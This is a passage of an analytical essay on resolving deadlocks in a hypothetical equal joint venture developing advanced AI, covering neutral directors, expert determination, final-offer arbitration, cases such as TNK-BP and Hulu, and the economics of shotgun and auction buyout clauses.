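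Hart and Moore illustrate the problem with a yacht. A chef, a skipper and a wealthy customer can each make an investment worth 240. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, neither can use the yacht without the other, so each expects to keep only 120 of the 240 from their own investment. The customer has to bargain with both and keeps 80. If the chef owns the whole yacht, the chef keeps 240, the skipper still keeps 120, and the customer's share rises to 120. Hart and Moore conclude that one owner should control assets that are useless without each other.

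Budget, safety and release decisions about the same model are closely, though not completely, linked. This is a reason to give them all to one partner, but doing so would amount to giving that partner majority control of the project's most important work. Alternatively, partners A and B could weaken the links by reserving a fixed share of computing time for safety tests and agreeing in advance which results a model must achieve before release. B could then set the rest of the budget without controlling the tests. But the reserved share might be too small to deal with a danger that neither partner had foreseen.

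Other subjects are easier to separate. Within an agreed budget, A could choose research methods and B could choose suppliers. Either partner could also have the power to disconnect a model in an emergency, but both would have to agree to restart it. A partner could abuse that power to win another argument, but not to launch something dangerous.

A contract can also transfer control when a specified event occurs. Hart describes research on venture capital contracts in which investors gain control if a company's earnings or net worth fall below an agreed level, while founders keep or regain it if the company does well. A and B could give B the casting vote on security spending if intruders obtained a model, or if a model failed a listed security test. But unlike earnings, which appear in the accounts, a test result depends on who designs and runs the test. A would have a reason to prefer easy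 tests, because it would lose power if a model failed.

A list does not solve the dispute over whether a model counts as AGI. If A had the last word, it could end B's sales rights early. If B had it, B could keep those rights by never agreeing that the model qualifies. The two usual reasons for choosing a decision-maker are greater expertise and having more to lose. Here the first favors A, which has more technical expertise, and the second favors B. Both partners also have a financial interest in the answer.

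## The case for a neutral decision-maker

The simplest argument for letting a neutral decision-maker break ties is that an outsider with no share in the project would neither gain nor lose money by ruling that a model counts as AGI. Neither partner surrenders control to the other, and both risk an unfavorable ruling. A partner that would never give the other a casting vote may accept giving one to an outsider.

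A neutral also reduces what a partner can gain from delay. Suppose last year's budget was $40 million, A now wants $60 million, and both expect a neutral to choose about $50 million. Without a neutral, B can keep spending at $40 million by refusing to negotiate. With one, refusing only delays the increase briefly, so both partners do better to agree on about $50 million and save the cost of the procedure. Supporters also expect both sides to moderate their demands, because each has to persuade someone who does not share its interests.

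### A vote on the board

TransPerfect's bylaws provided for a third director, and an independent one could have broken the founders' ties. An independent director is a board member whom neither partner employs or instructs. This director reads the same papers as the others and can vote at the meeting where the tie arises. No court has to enforce the vote, because the result is the company's own decision. But the vote cannot make a partner put in more money unless the contract requires the partners to fund whatever the board approves.

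Few joint ventures have a neutral director. Gibson Dunn's *Joint Venture Governance Best Practices for JV Board Directors and Dealmakers* (2022) gives Ankura's figures for 272 boards. Only 16% had a director whom all the owners had appointed to represent their collective interests. Another 4% had a "quasi-independent" director, whom one owner had nominated to represent its own interests and who would therefore not be a neutral tie-breaker. Ankura's *Q&A with Two Independent JV Directors* (2019) defines "independent" to exclude only current executives of an owner and current employees of the venture's management, so an owner's recently retired executive could qualify. A and B would need a stricter test that also covered past jobs, shareholdings and consulting fees.

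A director who needs both partners' support for reappointment also has a reason to favour them alternately, whatever the merits. A single long term removes that temptation, but the partners must then agree on a successor, possibly during a dispute. An appointing authority can fill the seat if they cannot agree.

A neutral decision-maker with a vote on everything would decide every serious disagreement between the partners. Nadorff and McNeal add that outsiders who do not know the daily business may be reluctant to make uninformed decisions. One aerospace and defence venture solved both problems by limiting its independent director's role. The partners had argued over which business belonged to the venture. According to Ankura, they gave the director sole authority to decide whether an opportunity fell within the scope of their deal, and no other vote. The director had to compare a proposal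 with the contract, not judge whether it was a good investment. Ankura does not report how often the director ruled or whether the losing partner complied willingly.

### Experts and arbitrators

Partners who want to keep outsiders off the board can instead refer individual disputes to one. In expert determination, a named specialist gives a binding answer to a narrow technical or valuation question, such as whether a data centre meets its specification. The expert relies largely on their own knowledge and usually holds no formal hearing. Nadorff and McNeal's model clause allows 30 days for an opinion, but the partners must already have chosen the expert, possibly the company's auditor, and agreed the terms of engagement.

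The article also describes a way to appoint an expert when the partners do not trust each other's choice. Each partner picks an appraiser. If the two valuations are close enough, their average is binding. If not, the two appraisers choose a third, whose figure must fall between the first two. The partners do not have to agree on anything after the dispute begins, though the contract still needs an appointing authority in case one partner refuses to pick an appraiser.

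In arbitration, one partner files a claim, both submit arguments and evidence, and one or three arbitrators issue a binding award. Scherer suggests one arbitrator for disputes of up to €500,000 and three for larger ones. If a partner fails to name an arbitrator, the institution running the case appoints one, so a partner cannot stop the process by staying away. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) is one of the main institutions. It registered 881 arbitrations in 2025 and had 1,869 pending at the end of the year (ICC, 2026). It also handled 13 cases under its separate rules for appointing arbitrators in proceedings it does not run.

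Joint owners do use these procedures. Clifford Chance's *LCIA publishes 2024 annual casework report* (2025) states that 15% of arbitrations at the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) arose from shareholder, share purchase or joint venture agreements. But that category includes buyers' claims against sellers over the price of a company, so the figure does not show how often arbitrators resolve board deadlocks.

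Ordinary arbitration is slow. ICC cases that ended in a final award took a median of 23 months and an average of 27, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Mondaq's *LCIA updates costs and duration analysis* gives a median of 20 months in London. A 23-month case would last more than nine times as long as A and B's 74-day escalation ladder.

The ICC also has an expedited procedure with a six-month timetable. DWF's *What the 2025 ICC statistics really tell us* counted 169 new expedited cases in 2025 and found that 65% of expedited awards were issued on or around that timetable. For contracts signed from 2021 until the end of May 2026, the procedure applies by default to disputes of up to $3 million. A dispute over an AGI budget would be far larger, so A and B would have to opt in through their contract. The 65% figure comes mostly from smaller cases, so theirs might take longer.

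| Neutral | Suitable question | Time to a decision | If the loser ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent director | Any matter on which the contract gives a vote | The next board meeting | The company acts on the vote |
| Expert | One technical or valuation question | 30 days in Nadorff and McNeal's clause | The winner sues or starts an arbitration for breach of contract |
| Arbitrators, expedited | A dispute that needs little evidence | About six months | The winner enforces the award in court |
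| Arbitrators, ordinary procedure | A complex dispute about legal rights | A median of 20 to 23 months | The winner enforces the award in court |

A major advantage of arbitration over an expert's answer is that, under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries must generally enforce awards made in other countries. If A wins an award in Paris and B refuses to pay, A can ask a court in any of these countries where B has assets to enforce it. The court does not decide the dispute again and can refuse enforcement only on limited grounds, for example if the arbitration agreement was invalid, B had no proper chance to present its case, the arbitrators ruled on something outside their mandate, or enforcement would violate the country's public policy.

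The Convention works best for enforcing payments. A court can seize B's bank account to pay an overdue instalment, but it cannot easily make A's researchers do their best work on a project that A opposed. A and B can rely less on the courts by agreeing that a proposal counts as approved once the neutral has ruled for it, so that managers can act without another vote, though A's effort would still be harder to secure than B's money.

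### Rights and business judgement

Arbitrators are trained to settle disputes about rights, such as whether B paid an instalment on time or whether a licence covers a new model. They do this by applying the contract's rules to the facts the parties supply. Whether the company should spend $40 million or $60 million next year is a business judgement, and two competent directors can read the same evidence and disagree because they want different things from the venture.

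Scherer considers arbitration most suitable for legal questions and for factual or technical ones that an expert can answer. He notes that partners often refuse to let outsiders make strategic decisions that have no objectively correct answer. His first solution is to sort the subjects in advance, sending some to arbitration and others to another procedure, such as a buyout. His second is to let the partners decide whether to arbitrate each dispute when it arises. Deciding case by case preserves their freedom, but a partner that gains from delay can refuse arbitration.

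If A and B want a neutral to make business decisions, their contract has to supply the missing standard. "The best interests of the company" is too vague, because both could honestly claim to be following it. They could instead tell the neutral to choose the budget more likely to reach the next milestone by its agreed date without exceeding the partners' total promised investment. The neutral would then have to forecast costs and results, which is difficult, but the partners could argue from evidence.

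The standard will favour one partner over the other. A strict milestone helps A, which wants to train a larger model, and a strict spending limit helps B. The partners therefore have to bargain over the standard when they sign, though neither knows then exactly which disputes will arise. The ICC's rules allow arbitrators to decide by what seems fair, rather than by law, only if the parties have agreed to this. A clause recording that agreement lets the arbitrators make a business judgement but gives no guidance on how to make it.

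### Making the arbitrator choose between two offers

An arbitrator who compromises can encourage extreme demands. Armstrong (2004), in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, models an arbitrator who averages the two sides' proposals with a figure of their own. Suppose the arbitrator gives half the weight to their own figure and a quarter to each proposal. If one side raises its demand by $10 million, the award rises by $2.5 million. That side loses nothing by asking for more, so both sides make the most extreme proposals they can.

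Final-offer arbitration, the "baseball" form found in one of the 30 agreements, removes this incentive because the arbitrator must choose one side's offer. A partner that asks for too much is more likely to lose everything it asked for, but the two offers still do not converge.

Suppose A and B both expect the arbitrator's preferred budget to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $50 million and a standard deviation of $10 million, so it has about a two-thirds chance of lying between $40 million and $60 million. A offers a higher budget *a* and B a lower one *b*. The arbitrator chooses whichever offer is closer to the preferred budget, so A wins if the preferred budget is above the midpoint between the offers.

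Neither partner can improve its expected result when A offers about $62.5 million and B about $37.5 million. Each then wins half the time. If A asks for another $1 million, it gains that amount when it wins, or $0.5 million on average. But the higher offer also raises the midpoint between the offers by $0.5 million, which lowers A's chance of winning by about two percentage points. Since losing costs A the $25 million gap between the offers, the lower chance reduces its expected result by about $0.5 million, which cancels the gain. B faces the same calculation in reverse.

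In general, the gap *a* − *b* equals 1 divided by the height of the bell curve at its centre, or about 2.5 standard deviations. The offers would be about $56.3 million and $43.7 million if the standard deviation fell to $5 million, and about $75 million and $25 million if it rose to $20 million. *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) found that the gap is two or more standard deviations for most common distributions. The offers come closer only if the partners become more certain of what the arbitrator considers fair.

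These calculations assume that the partners care only about the average result. Partners who dislike risk have a further reason to settle, because the award in final-offer arbitration will be about $12.5 million above or below the mean, while a conventional arbitrator's award would have a standard deviation of $10 million. Armstrong concludes from his wider model that final-offer arbitration should work better than conventional arbitration.

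Laboratory experiments do not support that prediction. In *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson 2004), 48 pairs of students bargained over $2 in each of 20 two-minute rounds. They could see 100 past figures drawn from the same distribution the computer arbitrator used. Rounds ended without agreement more often under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two regression models. A hybrid that should in theory have made the offers converge did no better than final-offer arbitration.

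Dickinson suggests that both sides were too optimistic. In related experiments, the party that wanted a low number expected the arbitrator to favour 466 on average, and its opponent expected 524. The true mean was 500, with a standard deviation of 60. On the scale of A and B's budget, B would expect about $44 million and A about $54 million. Both would then see a $50 million settlement as a loss.

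The experiments also challenge the claim that a neutral encourages partners to settle. Dickinson's students agreed most often when there was no arbitrator and disagreement left both with nothing. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues had found the same in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990), and they found no fewer disputes under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. But losing the whole sum is harsher than most deadlocks. A joint venture usually keeps operating, and one partner may prefer the default to any compromise. The students had no such attractive default, so the experiments do not show that a neutral would make a partner like B less willing to bargain.

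In conventional arbitration, Ashenfelter and colleagues also found fewer disputes when the award was less predictable, which suggests that uncertainty frightened people into settling. Clear guidance to the arbitrator would bring A's and B's final offers closer together, but it could also make each less afraid of a ruling and so less willing to settle.

Major League Baseball offers evidence from real disputes. Fox Sports' *MLB Arbitration* reports that 166 players were eligible for salary arbitration at the start of the January 2026 deadline day; 148 reached agreements and 18 exchanged figures with their clubs. AP's *Marlins win arbitration hearing vs. pitcher Calvin Faucher* (2026) reports a final count of 12 rulings, eight of them in the players' favor. About 93% of the eligible players therefore avoided a ruling.

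The largest gap that year was between the $32 million that pitcher Tarik Skubal asked for and the $19 million that the Detroit Tigers offered. Skubal won, although the panel had few close precedents. CBS Sports' *Tarik Skubal wins arbitration case vs. Tigers* reports that the previous record salary for a pitcher at that stage was $19.75 million. The wide gap fits Brams and Merrill's theory, though one case is not enough to test it.

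It is unclear whether the final-offer rule caused the high settlement rate, because no comparable group of players used ordinary arbitration. Some clubs also refuse to negotiate one-year contracts after the two sides submit their figures, which encourages deals just before the deadline. Salary disputes suit the method unusually well because they concern one number, the parties can compare many similar players, and everyone knows the timetable. A dispute over the budget for a model larger than any built before would have few of these advantages.

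### What neutrals did at TNK-BP

The Russian oil company TNK-BP used both independent directors and arbitrators during its ten years as a joint venture. BP formed it in 2003 with AAR, a group of investors named after their companies Alfa, Access and Renova, and each side owned half. In 2008 AAR accused the chief executive, Robert Dudley, of running the company in BP's interests and demanded that he leave. BP defended him and accused AAR of trying to seize control. Dudley left Russia that July after visa difficulties.

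In September 2008 the partners agreed to replace Dudley and change the board. Each partner would name four directors, and three independents would join them, including the former German chancellor Gerhard Schröder. On any matter that needed only a simple majority of the eleven votes, either partner's four directors could now win by voting together with two independents. The agreement ended the open conflict over Dudley, but the partners had negotiated it themselves before the independents took their seats.

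The next major dispute was about contractual rights. In January 2011 BP agreed to exchange shares with Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, and explore the Arctic with it. AAR argued that the shareholder agreement required BP to pursue such projects in Russia through TNK-BP. The High Court in London temporarily blocked the deal on 1 February, less than three weeks after BP announced it, and arbitrators extended the block in March. The deal lapsed in May.

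Like the question the aerospace venture gave its independent director, this one concerned which business belonged to the partnership, so nobody had to decide whether exploring the Arctic was wise. The temporary order also shows why the median length of an arbitration can exaggerate the delay. A partner that needs to stop something can get an order in weeks, which may settle the matter in practice if the opportunity has a deadline, but there is no equally quick remedy for a partner that wants permission to start something.

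BP and AAR still wanted different things for TNK-BP after independent directors joined its board. By 2012, resignations among these directors, who were meant to prevent deadlock, had helped cause it by leaving the board without a quorum. Mikhail Fridman of AAR resigned as chief executive that May. In October, Rosneft agreed to buy both partners' 50% stakes, and it completed the purchase in March 2013 for about $55 billion in cash and shares. TNK-BP lasted more than four years after the 2008 agreement, but we cannot tell from one case how much the new board helped it last that long.

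### Which of A and B's ties could a neutral break?

The budget is a business judgement, but a neutral decision-maker could settle it under a clear standard. A small panel could choose between the partners' final offers within a few weeks if A and B had selected its members when they signed the contract. The partners can correct a poor decision in the following year's budget, which makes the risk easier to accept. However, few comparable projects exist, so the offers may be far apart. Both could also be bad, such as a reckless training plan with excellent security and a cautious plan with too little security. Letting the panel choose training and security spending separately would help, provided the two choices are compatible.

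An expert can determine whether a model has passed the safety tests that the partners agreed on. Deciding whether those tests are enough is harder, particularly if someone discovers a danger that the partners did not foresee. The expert could estimate the chance of serious harm, but A and B would still have to say how much risk they accept. Final-offer arbitration is meant to prevent the arbitrator from choosing a compromise, so it has little purpose when the only choice is whether or not to release the model. The partners could instead submit release plans, each with a date, a list of tests and a limit on who may use the model.

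A and B could let a neutral decision-maker approve a limited release that the company can withdraw, but require both partners' consent before anyone publishes the model's weights, because a wrong approval may be impossible to reverse. B would keep its veto over the most dangerous step but could no longer cost A a year's revenue by repeatedly asking for another test.

The dispute over whether a model counts as AGI is the one best suited to a neutral decision-maker, because it concerns what the contract means and whether the facts meet its definition. OpenAI and Microsoft have agreed on an expert panel for a similar question. A and B could have technical experts examine the model and leave any argument about the wording to arbitrators. They could also place B's disputed sales revenue in a separate account from the day A requests a ruling. The winner would receive the money, so B would gain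 little by prolonging the case.

Suitable experts might be hard to find. Scherer warns that arbitrators with the right knowledge can be scarce even in ordinary joint ventures, and people who understand the most advanced AI models often work for the companies that develop them or own shares in those companies. The experts would also need access to A's unpublished methods, so A would have a reason to object to anyone who might later join a rival.

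Even impartial experts need a usable definition. They must decide which tasks to test, how many failures to allow and whose wages to use when comparing the model's costs with people's. A and B could settle those points in advance with a fixed set of tests, but A might then train a model to pass them without giving it the broader abilities the definition describes. If A and B leave the points open, the experts will set the boundary, and B's right to sell the models may depend more on who sits on the panel than on what the contract says.

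## The case for one partner buying the other out

A neutral third party can settle one dispute and leave the partners just as divided over the next, as BP and AAR were at TNK-BP. A buyout ends the disagreement by leaving the company with one owner. Suppose A values the whole company at $100 million and B values it at $80 million, because they have different plans for it. While they block each other, it is worth only $60 million. Either partner could pay the other more than $30 million, the value of the seller's half during the deadlock, and still gain.

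TransPerfect also ended up with a single owner, but only after its founders spent almost four years in court and went through an auction open to competitors. A buyout clause settles in advance how the partners will decide who buys and at what price. *Shoot-Out Clauses in Partnerships and Close Corporations* (Fleischer and Schneider, 2012) notes that such a clause allows a quick exit even after the partners have stopped negotiating. The partners don't need a judge to order a sale or an outsider to decide whose business plan is better.

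### How the clauses set a price

Buyout clauses differ in who names the price and who may buy. In the examples below, half the company is worth $50 million to A and $40 million to B.

Under a shotgun clause, partner A names a price and partner B chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. If B values half the venture at $40 million, it will sell its half at $45 million and buy A's at $35 million. The contract must also cover what happens if B does not reply. The sample clause in Gardot's *To Shoot or not to Shoot* (2019) lets the drafter choose whether silence counts as accepting or rejecting A's offer to buy B's shares. If it counts as rejecting, B has to buy A's shares.

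In a Texas shoot-out, both partners bid. In the open version, A might offer $36 million for B's half. B can accept or make a higher offer for A's half, and the contract sets a minimum increase. If each bid rises by a minimum of 5%, B offers $37.8 million and A replies with about $39.7 million. B's next bid would have to be about $41.7 million, which is more than a half is worth to it, so B sells. A larger minimum increase shortens the process. Gardot, a lawyer at Airbus, objects that the first bidder has little reason to open with a fair price when it can bid again.

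In the sealed version, each partner gives its bid to a third person, who opens both at the same time. Under Nadorff and McNeal's model clause, the partners' representatives meet one last time. If they have not settled by 5 p.m., each must submit a cash offer by 5 p.m. on the next business day, and the higher bidder must buy at the price it offered. Fleischer and Schneider describe a variant in which the third person first determines a fair price, and the partner whose bid is closest to it buys. If the fair price is $43 million, A bids $47 million and B bids $41 million, B buys, even though A offered more.

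In a sale shoot-out, one partner offers to sell its half to the other. A might ask $45 million. If B refuses to buy, it must sell its own half to A for less than A asked. With a 10% reduction, B would receive $40.5 million. The reduction favours the partner that makes the offer. If A knows that B values its half at $40 million, A can ask just over $42.1 million, and B would rather sell its half for about $37.9 million than buy A's.

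The deterrent clause, by contrast, makes starting a buyout expensive. After A gives notice, an agreed procedure sets a fair value, and B can buy A's half at a discount or sell its own at a premium. Fleischer and Schneider give 20% as an example for both. If the fair value of a half is $45 million, B can buy for $36 million or sell for $54 million. Either way, A loses $9 million relative to fair value, so it has a reason to start only if it expects the deadlock to cost it more than that.

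Partners who want to know in advance who will leave can use options. A put option gives one partner the right to sell its share to the other, and a call option gives it the right to buy the other's share. A formula or an appraisal sets the price, so a rich partner cannot name a low price and count on the other being unable to match it. But under a put option, the remaining partner must have the money when the other decides to leave, and an appraisal takes time.

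The appraisal method can also change the result. Nadorff and McNeal's options include averaging the two closest of several appraisals, applying a premium or discount that depends on why the partners are separating, and choosing between the partners' own figures. Suppose three appraisers value the company at $70 million, $95 million and $100 million. Averaging the two closest figures values a half share at $48.75 million, while averaging all three values it at about $44.2 million.

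Disney and Comcast used put and call options for Hulu. Under their 2019 agreement, Comcast could later require Disney to buy its one-third share, and Disney could require Comcast to sell it. Independent appraisers would value the company, but Disney guaranteed a price based on a total value of at least $27.5 billion. Disney paid about $8.6 billion in late 2023, based on that minimum. Its appraiser then valued Hulu below the minimum and Comcast's valued it far above, so the process went to a third appraiser. In June 2025, Disney agreed to pay about $439 million more. Disney had controlled Hulu since 2019, so it could keep running the service during the long dispute over price. Equal partners would have to agree on who runs the company while the appraisers work.

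Authors use the names of these clauses inconsistently. Nadorff and McNeal use "Texas shoot-out" for a sealed auction in which the winner pays its own bid, and "Mexican shoot-out" for one in which the winner pays the loser's price. Gardot uses "Texas shoot-out" for a shotgun with repeated counter-offers, and her Mexican version lets the higher bidder make the other partner either sell at the lower price or buy at the higher one. Van Essen and Wooders (2024), in *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose*, call the ordinary shotgun a Texas shootout. Partners therefore need to compare the steps in the contract, since a clause's name may mislead them.

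### Cutting the cake

The shotgun works like the old method of sharing a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses a piece. Van Essen and Wooders trace written accounts of this method back nearly 3,000 years. The person cutting has a reason to make the pieces equal, because they could be left with either one. A can protect itself similarly by naming a price of $50 million, half of what it thinks the whole venture is worth. Whether it then buys or sells, it ends up with the equivalent of $50 million.

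A can do better if it knows that B values the company at $80 million. It names a price of just over $40 million for a half share, and B sells. A now owns a company it values at $100 million and has paid about $40 million, which leaves it with about $60 million. If B names the price and knows A's value, it can ask just under $50 million. A buys, and each ends up with about $50 million. A gets the company in both cases, but the partner that names the price gets almost all of the $10 million gain from the trade.

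The result can change when A does not know B's value. Suppose A thinks it could be anything from zero to $100 million, with every figure equally likely. If A names a price of *p* million for a half, B buys whenever its value is above 2*p*. The chance of that is 1 − 2*p*/100, and A then receives *p*. Otherwise A buys and is left with 100 − *p*. A's average result is therefore

*p*(1 − 2*p*/100) + (100 − *p*)(2*p*/100) = 3*p* − 4*p*²/100,

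which is highest when *p* is 37.5. At $37.5 million, A has a 75% chance of buying cheaply. But B, at $80 million, values a half at $40 million, so it buys. The company goes to the partner that values it less, and $20 million of value disappears, although neither partner made a mistake.

Under the same assumption, a partner that values the company at *x* million should name *x*/4 + 12.5 million, which is half of its value only when *x* is 50. If *x* is higher, the partner names less than half because it expects to buy. If *x* is lower, it names more than half because it expects to sell. The economist Preston McAfee showed more generally in *Amicable Divorce* (1992) that a shotgun may not give the company to the partner that values it most.

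In this example, the company goes to the wrong partner in one of every eight break-ups. Van Essen and Wooders calculate that the shotgun loses 6.25% of the gain from an ideal break-up. This loss is small, but the shotgun divides the remaining gain very unequally. On average, the partner that names the price ends up with about $27.1 million and the one that chooses ends up with about $38.5 million. Each would have had $25 million on average by keeping its half.

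Naming the price therefore becomes a disadvantage when the partners don't know each other's valuations. Both would rather choose whether to buy or sell, so each may wait for the other to name a price while the deadlock continues. Gardot recommends deadlines and an automatic next step in case neither gives notice. Tossing a coin to decide who names the price also ends the wait, but the partner selected still has a reason to set it too low or too high.

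Van Essen and Wooders solve this by tossing the coin only after both partners have named a price. The partner who named the higher price buys, at whichever of the two prices the coin selects. In the example, a partner with value *x* names *x*/3 + 8.3, in millions of dollars, so A names about $41.7 million, B names $35 million, and A buys. Because both partners follow the same formula, the one with the higher value always buys.

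De Frutos and Kittsteiner proposed another repair in 2008, in which the partners bid for the right to choose whether to buy or sell. The amount on a clock rises until one partner drops out. That partner receives the amount shown and then names the price in an ordinary shotgun clause. The payment compensates it for taking the worse role, so the partners bid against each other instead of delaying. In the model's equilibrium, the company goes to the partner that values it more.

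### When the right partner can buy

Economists call a break-up efficient if the company goes to the partner that values it most and the partners waste no money. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, asked when this is possible without a subsidy. In their model, each partner knows what the company is worth to it but not to the other, and takes part only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by keeping its share. They found that under these assumptions equal partners can always separate efficiently, even with a simple sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its own bid, the loser's bid or anything in between.

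The table applies their formulas, and those of Van Essen and Wooders, to A's $100 million and B's $80 million. In every row except the first, each partner thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $100 million. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Procedure | Buyer | Price of a half | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shotgun, A names the price and knows B's value | A | 40 | 60 | 40 |
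| Shotgun, A names the price | B | 37.5 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| Shotgun, B names the price | A | 32.5 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Both name prices before a coin toss | A | 35 or 41.7 | 65 or 58.3 | 35 or 41.7 |
| Sealed bids, winner pays its own bid | A | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Sealed bids, winner pays the loser's bid | A | 43.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 |

The auctions choose the right owner, but B can still receive less than the $40 million at which it values its half. Before it knows A's bid, B expects to gain on average, so it agrees to take part. A partner that judges the clause only by the final price may feel cheated.

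Equal shares discourage partners from misstating the company's value because neither knows whether it will buy or sell. A partner that exaggerates the value may have to buy at a high price, and one that understates it may have to sell at a low price. If the split is 90/10, the larger partner will almost certainly think of itself as a seller and have more reason to exaggerate, while the smaller partner resembles a buyer and has more reason to understate.

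For two partners whose values are independent and uniform, meaning that every value in the range is equally likely, the limit is exact. The partner hardest to persuade is the one whose chance of winning equals its present share, since on average it expects neither to buy nor to sell. After the procedure has given both partners a reason to bid honestly, the money left to persuade a partner with share *r* is 1/6 − *r*²/2, as a fraction of the highest possible value. Adding the amounts for both partners gives

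1/3 − (*r*₁² + *r*₂²)/2.

This is zero or more only if the squared shares sum to at most two-thirds, so each partner must hold between about 21% and 79%. If the highest possible value is $100 million, a 50:50 split leaves about $8.3 million to spare. A 90:10 split falls short by about $7.7 million on average, which an outsider would have to supply.

The limit depends on how the partners' valuations are distributed. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) cites a broader result by Fieseler and colleagues that an efficient break-up is possible whenever both valuations follow the same distribution, whatever it is, and neither partner owns more than three-quarters.

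A simple auction works over a narrower range of ownership splits. If the partners' values are uniformly distributed, it works only when neither partner owns more than 57.7%, because the auction treats them as equals and a larger owner would refuse to take part. Cramton and colleagues solve this by requiring a payment before a more complicated auction. At 70:30, the smaller owner would first pay the larger one $10 million. To calculate that payment, the drafter has to know how likely each value is, which the partners probably know better than the drafter does.

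A 50:50 company deadlocks easily, but it is also the easiest to break up efficiently, which is an advantage to weigh against Hart and Moore's objection to two vetoes. Cramton and colleagues suggest that this advantage may influence how people form partnerships. Their theory also weighs against giving the whole company to the winner of a coin toss. If B won, it could offer to sell to A, but B might hold out for too much and keep a company that A values more.

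### Agreeing before anyone knows the answer

The limit on unequal shares assumes that the partners decide whether to take part after learning their own values. A joint-venture contract can bind them earlier. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) shows that if both values come from the same distribution and the partners commit before learning them, an efficient break-up never needs a subsidy, whatever their shares. This recovers a theorem by Jagadeesan and Tordjman (2025).

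In the 90:10 partnership described earlier, the partners expect their shares to be worth $45 million and $5 million if they keep them. The higher of two independent values between zero and $100 million averages about $66.7 million, so giving the whole company to the partner who values it more creates an expected gain of about $16.7 million. Before they know their values, the partners can divide that gain so that both expect to benefit. The 90% owner may later discover that it values the company highly and would rather keep its share, so the contract works only if that owner cannot withdraw at that point.

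The theorem is a strong reason to write the buyout clause when the venture begins, but it does not cover partners who already know that the company will probably be worth more to one of them.

When there are more than two owners, they can sometimes form two groups and use an ordinary shotgun. Fleischer and Schneider consider this workable if the members of each group have the same interests. *The Multi-BMBY Mechanism* (Danino, Koren and Madmon, 2024) offers a method for owners who do not fall into two such groups. "BMBY" stands for "buy me or I will buy you out", another name for the shotgun.

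Suppose four owners each hold a quarter of a company, value the whole at $100 million, $90 million, $80 million and $60 million, and agree that at most three will stay. Everyone bids, and the third-highest bid sets the price at $80 million for the whole company. The lowest bidder sells its quarter for $20 million. The third-highest bidder has a 75% chance of staying, equal to the combined share of the top three, and otherwise sells too. It neither gains nor loses either way, because the price equals its own valuation. The remaining owners buy the available shares in proportion to their existing holdings.

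Danino and colleagues prove that no owner can gain by misstating its value. However, their method is designed to reduce the number of owners, but may leave more than one. In this example, there is a 25% chance that two equal owners remain, and they could deadlock again.

### Information, money and the ability to run the company

Most of these results assume that the value each partner places on the company does not depend on anything the other knows. That may be reasonable if the partners have different plans for the company, but it is less reasonable if A manages the company and knows that its main product is failing. Moldovanu (2002), in *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, finds that when one partner's information affects the other's value, unequal information becomes a major obstacle to an efficient break-up.

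Suppose the company is worth either $60 million or $140 million to both partners, and only A knows which. B considers the two equally likely and bids $50 million for a half. If the company is worth $60 million, A bids less and B pays $50 million for a half worth $30 million. If it is worth $140 million, A bids slightly more and B gives up a half worth $70 million. B loses about $20 million either way. B would have the same problem if it had to name the price under a shotgun clause, because A would know whether to buy or sell. B is better protected if A names the price, since A might then have to buy for too much or sell for too little if the price is unfair.

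The effect of a well-informed partner depends on the clause. Van Essen and Wooders report a 2018 model by Khoroshilov in which each partner has its own value, and the partner that names the price in a shotgun may also know the other's. With a shotgun, the right partner always ends up as owner if the one naming the price is certain to know the other's value. With an auction at the average of the two bids, this happens only if the potentially informed partner is certain to know the other's value or certain not to. If that partner only might know, neither procedure is fully efficient.

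Each partner also needs enough money to buy the other out. Cramton and colleagues assume that each can make any payment the procedure requires. If A knows that B can raise only $25 million, A can name $26 million in a shotgun. B then has to sell a half that it values at $40 million, because it can't afford to buy. A could do the same if B valued the whole company at $120 million, and the company would then go to the partner that values it less. Sealed bids would not help, since A could bid $26 million there too. More time to raise money might help B, but only if lenders or investors can value the company. A law that forbids B to own the whole company has the same effect as a lack of money.

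Finally, each partner has to be able to run the company after the other leaves. Gardot warns that technology licences may end, staff on loan may go home, and the departing partner may demand repayment of its loans. That partner may also be one of the company's main customers. If B values the company at $80 million assuming that A's engineers and licences will stay, the company might be worth only $30 million to B without them. A could then name just over $15 million for B's half and take control of a company that A values at $100 million. To prevent this, the contract can keep licences, staff and supplies available long enough for B to replace them. B's valuation then depends less on A's continued help, so A has to name a higher price to force B to sell.

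## Whether buyout clauses are used and whether the price is fair

Shotgun clauses are standard in some trades, but partners seldom use them. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) reports that even the most experienced lawyers have rarely, if ever, seen a partner trigger one. It cites a 2007 survey by NAREIT, a trade body for American real-estate investment companies. All 33 members who replied put the clause in their contracts, and 27 of them (82%) said it was rarely or never used. Fleischer and Schneider describe the same pattern in England and France.

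The survey covers one industry and doesn't explain why the clauses went unused. Perhaps few of these ventures ever deadlocked, or the partners deadlocked and then separated through an ordinary sale. The lack of use is a bad sign only if partners stayed deadlocked even though their contract gave them a way out.

### Why a plain offer pays better

Most shotgun clauses are optional. A partner that wants to separate can name a buy-or-sell price under the clause, or it can make an ordinary offer to buy the other's share or sell its own. Suppose partners A and B each own half of a deadlocked company that is worth $400 million and would be worth $500 million if either owned it alone. If A uses the clause, the best price it can name for a half is $250 million, which leaves each partner with $250 million. But B's half is worth only $200 million while the deadlock lasts, so B gains by accepting an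 ordinary offer of $201 million. A then keeps $299 million. Using the clause would cost A almost $50 million, because it gives B half of the gain from separating.

Brooks and colleagues model this difference. A coin toss picks one partner to make a single offer, and if the other refuses a plain offer, the two remain joint owners. When both know what the company is worth, the partner making the offer always prefers a plain one, and the other accepts it.

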